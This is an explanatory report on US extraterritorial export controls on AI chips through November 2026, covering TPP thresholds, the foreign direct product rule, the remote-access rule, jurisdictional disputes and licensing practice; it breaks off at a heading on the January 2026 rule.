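# Export controls on AI chips beyond US borders: whether they can last, and what they cost

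## What do the export controls on AI chips cover, and what would it take for them to last?

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and to the machines that make those chips, chiefly to keep both from China. The rules cover sales from the United States and many goods that companies make, resell or use in other countries. This reach abroad, called extraterritorial control, matters because most of the supply chain lies outside the United States.

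### The supply chain

Most of the disputes concern AI chips designed by two Californian companies, Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). Their engineers use specialised design software, a market led by the American firms Cadence and Synopsys. Neither Nvidia nor AMD owns a chip factory, so they send their finished designs to the manufacturer TSMC in Taiwan, which prints them onto silicon. TSMC uses its 4-nanometre process for Nvidia's H100 and H200, which belong to the Hopper generation, and for the newer Blackwell chips, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP.

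A fast processor is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. The H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each made of memory chips piled on top of one another, and the H200 has six stacks of a newer type. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

The factories depend in turn on chipmaking equipment from a handful of suppliers. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the silicon, deposition tools lay down thin films of material, and etching tools cut parts of them away. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. It also dominates the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which China still imports. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States supply much of the rest of the equipment. Making chips also requires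 materials, light-sensitive coatings, packaging and testing, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

Washington directly controls only part of the chip supply chain. It can bar American companies such as Nvidia and Applied Materials from exporting their products. To restrict foreign companies such as ASML and TSMC, it must either persuade their governments or claim legal authority based on the American technology they use. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the US began trying to persuade other governments, mainly those of the Netherlands and Japan, in 2022.

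### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods with both civilian and military uses.

A company that wants to ship an item under the EAR first classifies it by finding its number on a published control list. Data-centre AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The company then checks where the item is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it, because any of these can trigger a licence requirement. If one does, the company applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other government departments.

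For AI chips, the most important destinations are the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China and names Macau separately. A licence may also be required because of who the user is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may receive controlled items only under licence, because it judges that they work, or might work, against US security or foreign policy interests. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, is the best-known organisation on the list.

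BIS also announces how it will judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses a licence unless the applicant shows strong reason to grant it. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption. In its October 2023 rule, BIS (2023) adopted a presumption of approval for most buyers in the newly covered countries outside D:5 and Macau, so the licence requirement there worked more as a check on diversion than as a ban.

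Much of the controls' reach comes from covering reexports and in-country transfers. A reexport is the movement of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, as when a server maker in Malaysia ships H100s to Shenzhen. An in-country transfer moves the item to a new user or use within one foreign country, so if the Shenzhen buyer passes the servers to a firm in Beijing, that firm's identity matters too. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". An H100 made in Taiwan comes under that jurisdiction through the foreign direct product rule, which places foreign-made goods under US control because US technology, software or equipment was used to make them.

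### Measuring a chip

BIS needs a number that separates the chips it controls from those it does not. The 2023 rule introduced total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the speed on the maker's datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels this out. For example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800, the level at which the 2023 rule controls a chip whatever its size. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts,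 and if it has several processing units, their values are added together.

Chipmakers often advertise speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data, but BIS counts only the speed without it. Nvidia's H100 and H200 pages both list 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. According to a footnote in Nvidia's H100 datasheet, such figures assume sparsity, and the speed without it is half as high, or 1,979 trillion. The TPP of either chip is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

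The H20, a slowed-down Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a very different score. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* lists it at 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16, and multiplying either figure by its bit length gives 2,368.

| Chip | Speed at 8 bits, without sparsity (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
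|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.49 | 4.0 |

Besides the 4,800 TPP threshold, BIS set limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because it worried that buyers would combine larger numbers of smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density reaches 5.92. (IFP puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the threshold, which fits the 1,600 threshold and not the 4,800 one.) A milder category begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 cutoff, and its large die, about 814 square millimetres, keeps its density to about 2.9, below the 3.2 cutoff. These figures strongly suggest that Nvidia designed the chip around the rule.

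TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from memory, which is in the last column of the table. When a trained model answers questions, memory bandwidth usually limits it more than raw calculation speed does, and the H20 has more bandwidth than the H100. TPP can also mislead when comparing chips from different generations. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, does 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 5,000 trillion at 8 bits, which gives TPPs of 60,000 and 40,000. The higher TPP is the one that counts, but IFP found in December 2025 that AI companies were not yet using the extra 4-bit speed to train their models.

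### What the controls are for

BIS justified the 2023 rule on military grounds. It wanted to keep China from using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, modern conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and it argued that AI models trained on such chips could improve weapon design and make military planning, logistics and decisions faster and more accurate. The Congressional Research Service says the controls are also meant to preserve the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's progress. The main objection is that the controls may backfire, because Chinese buyers who cannot get American chips will buy Chinese ones, and their money and experience will strengthen Nvidia's rivals. A member of Congress gave BIS an early version of this objection, passing on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap.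 CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that domestic suppliers would reach half of China's AI chip market in 2026. It is harder to say how much of that shift the controls caused, since Beijing had adopted a plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first of these rules.

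### The rules in order, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and some chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- 17 November 2023: the TPP and density thresholds take effect, and the licence requirement spreads to more countries.
- 2 December 2024: in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the agency widens its hold on foreign-made equipment.
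- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approves sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, with 15% of the proceeds to go to the US government.
- 30 September 2025: BIS issues the Affiliates Rule, which extends listing restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones.
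- 10 November 2025: BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, by a notice in the Federal Register (2025).
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China in return for a payment to the government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) recounts.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves exports of H200-class chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
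- 31 May 2026: BIS reminds exporters that the licence requirement follows companies based in D:5 countries wherever they operate, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: BIS extends the controls to remote access, adds licence requirements for five more countries and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Five conditions for the controls to last

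An export control lasts in a useful sense only if it keeps denying its targets something they cannot readily get elsewhere. It can remain in force for years after it stops doing so. To stay effective, a control seems to require a technical lead that rivals cannot soon overcome, matching controls by other suppliers, enforcement, costs that those who pay them can bear, and steady domestic support. Congress anticipated most of these conditions in the 2018 Act's statement of policy.

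The technical lead is a question of what export lawyers call foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer can get the controlled item, or a good substitute, from suppliers outside the control. Congress wrote in the U.S. Code that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective in preventing end-users from acquiring those items", and that the government should limit such controls to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the previous statute, as amended in 1988, barred the government from maintaining a unilateral national security control unless it had determined that no foreign supply existed. The present law only advises caution, so BIS may keep a control after substitutes appear, though the control will be less effective. The quantity of substitutes matters as much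 as their quality. A Chinese chip that equals the H200 on paper does little to undermine the controls if Chinese factories can make only a few of them. IFP expects Chinese output to stay small, but that assumes the United States and its allies keep up their controls on chipmaking equipment.

The same statement of policy describes multilateral controls as the "most effective" and directs the government to seek consistent rules, consistently enforced, from other countries. Washington needs this cooperation less for the best AI chips, where American designers have had few foreign competitors and a US rule can be fairly effective by itself. It needs it more for chipmaking equipment. If the Dutch company ASML or Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell a Chinese factory what Applied Materials cannot, the factory still gets its machine and the American company loses the order. Members of both parties introduced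 the MATCH Act in April 2026 to tighten the equipment controls and align Dutch and Japanese restrictions with them, as FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) reports.

For enforcement, the Act calls for monitoring, intelligence, investigation, suitable penalties and the ability to stop unapproved shipments quickly. This is difficult because the transactions often take place between two foreign countries or involve no shipment. By 2023, BIS was already citing reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the agency's November 2026 rule as a way to stop customers from getting around the controls by using chips in third countries over a network. Each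 extension of this kind gives BIS more to monitor in places where it depends on local governments for help.

Congress instructed the executive branch to use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the US economy, and to keep evaluating their effect on American technological leadership. The second instruction matters because Nvidia and the equipment makers pay for research out of sales, so a control that cuts deeply into revenue could erode the technical lead that makes the control work. Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies also lose Chinese customers, and buyers in countries that are not under suspicion face paperwork and delay, which gives their governments a reason to resist the controls or look for other suppliers.

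Of the conditions for the controls to last, steady domestic support is the one the statute does least to secure. Congress asked for a system that is "transparent, predictable, and timely", but it left the executive wide discretion to change course, and successive administrations have used it. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards broader controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". The remote-access rule fits that trend, but the treatment of the H200 fits less well, since the chip went from near-certain refusal to a possible licence in January 2026. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and abandoned it in May. Chip factories take years to build, so companies deciding whether to equip them with American machines have to guess what the rules will be when they open.

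## How can US law govern chips made and used in other countries?

BIS claims authority over a chip sale from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre, even though neither company is American and nothing crosses the US border. It bases the claim on American technology used to make the chip, American parts inside a product, or the American nationality of the people who do the work. Since November 2026 it has also regulated how data centres abroad use the chips they already have. Under each of these rules, a foreign company must, much like an exporter in California, find out whether the transaction needs a licence and, if so, wait for one.

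### Goods made with American technology

Most of the controls' reach comes from the foreign direct product rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can come under the EAR in two ways. The first is if someone abroad makes it directly with listed American technology or software, as when engineers in Shanghai lay out a chip with a program from Cadence. The second is if it comes from a factory where some "major component" is itself a product of American technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment, even if it was made outside the United States. One American-designed etching machine on a Taiwanese production line is therefore enough to bring that line's chips under the rule.

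An item subject to the EAR does not automatically need a licence. Each version of the rule covers certain goods when they are meant for a particular destination, buyer or use. The table lists the main combinations for chips, based on BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), with the advanced computing version updated to November 2026.

| Version | Foreign-made goods covered | Trigger |
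|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2020 | Any item | The supplier knows that the item will go into a Huawei product, or that Huawei is a party to the deal |
| Other listed organisations, 2022 | Any item | The same test, for organisations with a separate mark on the Entity List |
| Advanced computing, 2022 | AI chips and computers that contain them | At first, a Chinese destination; now any destination |
| Supercomputers, 2022 | Any item | The supplier knows that the item is for a supercomputer in China or Macau |
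| Equipment by destination, December 2024 | The more advanced chipmaking equipment | The supplier knows that the equipment is going to Macau or a D:5 country |
| Equipment by buyer, December 2024 | Much other chipmaking equipment | The supplier knows that a specially marked organisation on the Entity List is involved |

Knowledge, in these tests, includes having reason to know, so a supplier gains nothing by failing to ask.

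BIS wrote the Huawei version of the rule because adding Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019 had not stopped TSMC from making Huawei's phone chips in Taiwan. American suppliers needed licences after the listing, but an older version of the rule covered only foreign goods that were themselves under national security controls, and phone chips were not. In May 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American tools. In August it added other companies' chips, if the supplier knew they would end up in a Huawei product. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

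In February 2022, Global Compliance News' *United States BIS issues final rule* (2022) still named Huawei companies as the target of this version. Later that year, BIS used the same approach against Chinese organisations that it accused of involvement in advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

The advanced computing version covers AI chips by type, whether or not the buyer is listed. BIS has expanded where it applies in stages. In 2023 the agency added more countries, as well as companies operating anywhere whose parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The AI Diffusion Rule made the coverage worldwide in January 2025. When BIS formally rescinded most of that rule in November 2026, it kept the worldwide scope, which Morrison Foerster calls "a major development." An H100 made in Taiwan therefore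 stays under US jurisdiction wherever it goes, and BIS can attach new conditions to it later.

The equipment versions of December 2024 rely on a less direct link to American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security had found that Chinese chip factories were still buying foreign machines that depended on American technology, in some cases only through the chips inside them. It therefore covered machines containing a chip from a factory that uses American equipment. For example, a South Korean company might build a deposition machine with its own technology and fit it with a controller chip from Taiwan. If the Taiwanese factory used an American etching machine to make that chip, the South Korean machine may need a US licence before it goes to China.

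BIS also concluded from its supply-chain data that any chip can be presumed to have been made with at least one qualifying American tool. The presence of even one chip in a listed machine is now a "red flag", a warning sign that the seller must resolve before shipping. In effect, the seller has to show that none of the machine's chips came from a factory that uses such tools, and on BIS's account of the industry very few sellers could. BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries whose governments can control such exports themselves.

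For the marked organisations, BIS promised case-by-case review when an uncontrolled foreign machine performs the same function, which is a concession to foreign availability.

### Goods with American parts

The de minimis rule covers a foreign product if enough of its value comes from controlled American content, meaning parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination. For China, the limit is usually 25% of the product's value. If a $10 million machine contains $2 million of such parts, the share is 20%, and the maker can ship it to China without a US licence unless another rule applies.

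In December 2024 BIS set the limit on American content at zero for a long list of chipmaking equipment, so a single $50 chip could bring a machine worth millions under the EAR. The more advanced machines are covered if they contain an American chip of a listed type and are bound for Macau or a D:5 country. Other machines on the list are covered if they contain such a chip and are bound for one of the specially marked organisations.

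The zero limit and the foreign direct product rule each block a way around the other. A toolmaker could avoid the zero limit by replacing an American chip with a Taiwanese one, but the Taiwanese chip would probably have been made with American tools. To avoid both rules, a toolmaker outside the exempt countries would need chips from a production line with no American equipment. Avoiding the rules by replacing American parts is therefore much harder than it looks from the parts list.

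### Work by Americans

A Chinese factory could still avoid the rules on goods by using equipment that contains no American technology, so since October 2022 BIS has also restricted people. "US persons" need a licence to support the development or production of certain advanced chips in China, even when they handle only foreign goods. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. Support can mean shipping an item, arranging its shipment or servicing it.

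For example, an American engineer employed by a Shanghai chip factory might repair a Chinese-built etching machine with Chinese spare parts. None of the hardware is subject to the EAR, but the engineer needs a licence because of the work itself and what the factory makes.

This rule binds only the engineer, but the factory loses access to the engineer's skills. It initially caused trouble for allied companies with American staff. In October 2023 BIS exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or in a group of partner countries, unless a company based in Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority of the employer. The rule now most affects Americans who work for Chinese companies. China can replace them over time by training its own engineers or hiring other foreigners, so this control probably weakens faster than one on a machine that only one company makes.

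### Renting chips instead of buying them

For years, a Chinese company that could not import AI chips could legally rent them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026), a client alert from a Washington law firm, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014. The customer received the results of a calculation but no hardware, software or controlled technology, so there was no export.

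The November 2026 rule narrows that position but does not fully reverse it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

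BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "advanced Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" for the controlled chips that earlier rules called AI chips. According to a footnote, an executive order, Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence, replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

The new section 744.24 controls chips by their intended use, so BIS did not have to declare the computing service an export. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips and servers if it knows they are for a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case. Knowledge includes reason to know, so a server maker cannot rely on the name on the order. BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign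 foundries (factories that make other companies' designs) to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

An operator could supply Chinese customers with 757 of them and stay below the line. In ordinary servers with eight chips each, the 95th server would cross it. Newer chips reach the threshold sooner. Nvidia's GB300, which has a TPP of 60,000, comes in racks of 72:

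12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips, or about 2.8 racks

Two full racks come to 8,640,000 and three to 12,960,000, so the third rack triggers the requirement. Meta used more than 16,000 H100s to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024, about 21 times the threshold. A Chinese start-up renting a few dozen chips would be well below the threshold, but a company training a large model would have trouble staying under it.

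Operators can't necessarily stay under the limit by splitting chips between buildings, because the control adds up computing power across "linked data centers". The law firm Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator has two sites near Kuala Lumpur, each with 400 H100s for Chinese customers. Each site has 6,332,800 TPP, well under the limit, but if the sites are linked, their combined total of 12,665,600 counts. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It also highlights the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as subjects for comment before the consultation closes on 19 January 2027.

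The control continues after delivery. A Malaysian operator might buy chips for local banks and a year later rent them to a company from Beijing. The servers stay in the same room, but the new use makes this an in-country transfer. Whoever makes the transfer must get a licence first, even if they had no part in the original purchase from the United States or Taiwan. A reseller also cannot avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign computer, because section 744.24 has no de minimis level.

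BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it judged that they did not pose the same security threat. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips. A cluster that ranks videos may also be able to train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption needs a way to find out what its customer is running.

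Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to the covered customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests BIS sees its leverage over installed chips as the power to refuse the operator's future orders, which is easier than switching off chips the operator already has.

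Older arrangements are in an awkward legal position. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance telling genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. The November rule also addresses whether earlier data centres with Chinese remote users were legal, in statements that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". An operator that had relied on the 2009 opinion would have good reason to contest them.

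A large gap remains inside the United States. Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Section 744.24 covers only exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States.

### One chip from design to data centre

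The rules overlap. Suppose, for example, that a chip designer in Singapore is owned by a company in Shenzhen. It designs an AI chip with a TPP of 6,000, above the 4,800 threshold, has it made in Taiwan and sends it to Malaysia.

| Step | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Singapore team designs the chip with American software | Advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule | The design files come under the EAR because the designer has a Chinese parent |
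| A Taiwanese foundry makes the chip with American machines | The same rule, plus a presumption for foundries | The finished chip comes under the EAR |
| The foundry ships the chips to the designer's own site in Malaysia | Licence requirement based on the buyer's headquarters, in force since November 2023 | The shipment needs a licence, although nobody involved is in China |
| Alternatively, the designer sells the chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre | The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries | The shipment still needs a licence |
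| The data centre later rents more than 2,000 of the chips to Chinese companies | Section 744.24 | The data centre needs a licence for the change of use |

American vendors of chip-design software face a separate restriction, but only when they know that an advanced chip will be made in Macau or a D:5 country. Their customers can avoid it by using a Taiwanese foundry.

In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS tells foundries to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips. It does so because a designer might claim that its powerful chip is an ordinary one, and a foundry cannot easily tell what a customer will do with a finished chip. Foundries can set the presumption aside in specified ways, or if BIS has approved or authorised the designer. The November 2026 rule removed some of those ways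 for designers based in places that face a licence requirement for AI chips, or with parent companies there. The Singapore company meets both descriptions, so even if it were designing a phone chip, its foundry would have fewer ways to set the presumption aside.

The third step depends on where the customer's parent company is headquartered. CM Trade Law, a blog by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises sellers to trace a customer's ultimate owners, wherever the customer operates. The suspended Affiliates Rule would apply an ownership test to the Entity List too. Before November 2026, a seller would not have needed a licence to sell to a Malaysian company if the seller had no reason to expect the chips to go on to China.

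### What happens to a company that ignores the rules

Under the Export Control Reform Act, each wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil penalties without going to a criminal court. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum, originally $300,000 and since raised for inflation. On a $100 million shipment of servers, it could reach $200 million.

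The money is harder to collect if the company has no American bank account, office or subsidiary. BIS can then cut off its supplies by putting it on the Entity List or issuing an order that bars it from receiving items subject to the EAR. The foreign direct product rule covers so much foreign-made equipment and so many chips that such a ban can also affect the company's Taiwanese or Malaysian suppliers. A data centre operator that needs new Nvidia chips every few years, or a foundry that needs American spare parts every few weeks, has a strong reason to comply. The threat is much weaker for a company that already buys only Chinese equipment.

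The November rule adds pressure on governments. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips or a lower status in the US export control system. Nvidia has told its customers that they could face lawsuits under the rule if they serve Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

### The dispute over jurisdiction

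Under international law, a state can regulate conduct only if it has a recognised connection to that conduct. The least controversial connection is territory, which lets the United States regulate exports from California. Nationality lets it regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, such as an American engineer in Shanghai. Many states, including the United States, also claim authority over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home, such as an overseas cartel that raises prices for American buyers. A related principle allows a state to act against foreign conduct that threatens its security. The standard examples are counterfeiting its currency and spying on it.

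Neither territory nor nationality gives the United States jurisdiction over the sale from Taiwan to Malaysia. The remaining link is that the chip was made partly with American technology, and other governments have long disputed whether that is enough. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with goods based on American technology. The European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality, and that no rule of international law gave a state power over people abroad because of the origin of the things they held.

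That September, a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver seismic instruments bound for the Soviet Union despite the American restrictions. The court considered the company Dutch, so the United States had no authority over it based on nationality. It also found no direct effect on US territory that could justify the ban.

The American case today rests mainly on security, on the same military grounds that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives for the controls as a whole. BIS also argues that the equipment rules are consistent, because machines from the United States already needed licences for these Chinese factories, so foreign machines should too if they contain a critical component that "could not have been produced" without American technology. American law supports the agency, since Congress expressly applied the 2018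 Act to foreign persons. But a US statute cannot settle whether other countries have to accept this claim to jurisdiction.

Critics can reply that the security principle has no obvious limit if it covers every general-purpose product that might help an army. One chip in Malaysia could also cause harm only if someone rents it, trains a useful model on it and passes that model to a military. The security argument is more persuasive for a large cluster rented to a weapons laboratory than for a South Korean machine whose only American connection is the history of its controller chip.

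American officials can also present the rules as conditions of access. They can argue that nobody forces TSMC to buy machines from Applied Materials, and that a company that wants American technology can accept the terms that come with it. This argument is fairly strong when the buyer signed a contract containing those terms. It is weaker for TSMC in 2020, which had bought many of its machines before BIS wrote the Huawei rule, and very weak for a third company that only bought a chip. The presumption that every chip was made using an American tool weakens it further, because accepting a condition is hard to call voluntary when there is no alternative.

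The exemption for Japan, the Netherlands and others partly meets the critics' objections. BIS said it exempted these countries partly because their governments belong to multilateral export control groups and have the power to control the equipment themselves. This is close to the European position of 1982, that the government where a company is based should regulate its exports. Countries without the exemption can fairly ask why the same reasoning does not apply to them.

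No international court is likely to resolve the question soon. China brought a case at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States responded that the organisation should not judge matters of national security. A company could still sue in its own country's courts, as Sensor Nederland's customer did, and might well win, but the judgment would not oblige Nvidia or Applied Materials to keep supplying it.

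## What does a presumption of denial do, and how firmly has it been held?

A licence requirement lets the US government stop a sale, and the review standard sets how readily officials should do so. BIS reviewed licence applications for AI chips bound for China under a presumption of denial from October 2022 until January 2026, when it moved some of the best chips to case-by-case review. President Trump had already announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China.

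### How officials decide an application

An exporter applies to BIS, which has nine days to check the application and pass it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If they all agree, BIS issues the decision.

Disagreements go to the Operating Committee. Its chair, a Commerce official, hears the other departments but decides alone. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members, and finally to the president. A 1995 executive order gives the government 90 days to settle an application or send it to the president, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant. This procedure favours Commerce in close cases, because another department has to involve senior officials to overturn Commerce's decision.

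Exporters can respond to BIS's reasons before a refusal becomes final, and they can appeal within the Commerce Department. But the 2018 Act rules out the usual court challenge to an agency's decision.

The review standard matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a Shanghai hospital wants 16 controlled chips to analyse scans, and officials can't tell whether a military laboratory will also use them. Under a policy of denial, they refuse, and the hospital's explanation normally makes no difference. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the exporter gives them a strong reason to think the chips will stay in the hospital. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the medical benefit against the risk and can approve the export despite the doubt.

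Officials largely decide what counts as a strong reason. *H.R. 8284*, a House bill before Congress, would give Commerce 90 days to publish the standards and factors that licensing officers should consider under a presumption of denial. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, proposed similar language in a June 2026 amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026).

A presumption of denial also discourages companies from applying. When the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed the standard for some chips in January 2026, it predicted about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when denial is not presumed. Refusal rates therefore understate the effect of a presumption, because they leave out sales for which companies never sought a license.

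Slow decisions can have a similar effect. The average processing time for all export licences rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, according to a July 2026 letter to BIS on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026). BIS also processed 20% fewer applications in 2025 than in earlier years. The letter cites reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely despite the 90-day limit. An exporter whose application is held may lose the customer without receiving a refusal it could appeal.

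### How firmly BIS held the presumption before 2025

Huawei's suppliers often obtained licences despite the presumption of denial. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 69% of applications to supply the company, granting licences worth $61 billion, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021. But BIS had promised case-by-case review for equipment below the 5G standard, so many of these approvals may not have been subject to the presumption. *McCaul Shares Updated Data on Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies*, which the committee published later under McCaul's chairmanship, put licences for blacklisted companies in China at more than $23 billion. Licence values are the most that companies could ship, and actual sales may be much lower.

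BIS seems to have been stricter with AI chips. Before December 2025 it was not known to have licensed H100s for China. But Nvidia had little reason to apply, because it could design slower chips, such as the H20, that needed no licence. For the first two and a half years of the controls, the performance thresholds probably did more than the presumption to determine what Chinese companies could buy.

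### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia in a letter that the H20 now needed a licence for China. BIS can impose a requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. The letter also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips, neither of which TPP measures. Nvidia took a charge of billions of dollars on inventory and supplier orders it could no longer use.

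The administration reversed course in July, when it told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and it began granting them in August. Officials expected Nvidia to hand over 15% of the revenue, but the company told investors later that month that the government had published no regulation requiring this. AMD agreed to the same terms for its MI308. Over four months, the H20 went from needing no licence to being unavailable, and then to being available for a payment, while the published thresholds stayed the same.

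In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The H200's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, links the decision to a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026), the administration defended the sales by saying the chips were generations behind the latest technology.

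### The January 2026 rule

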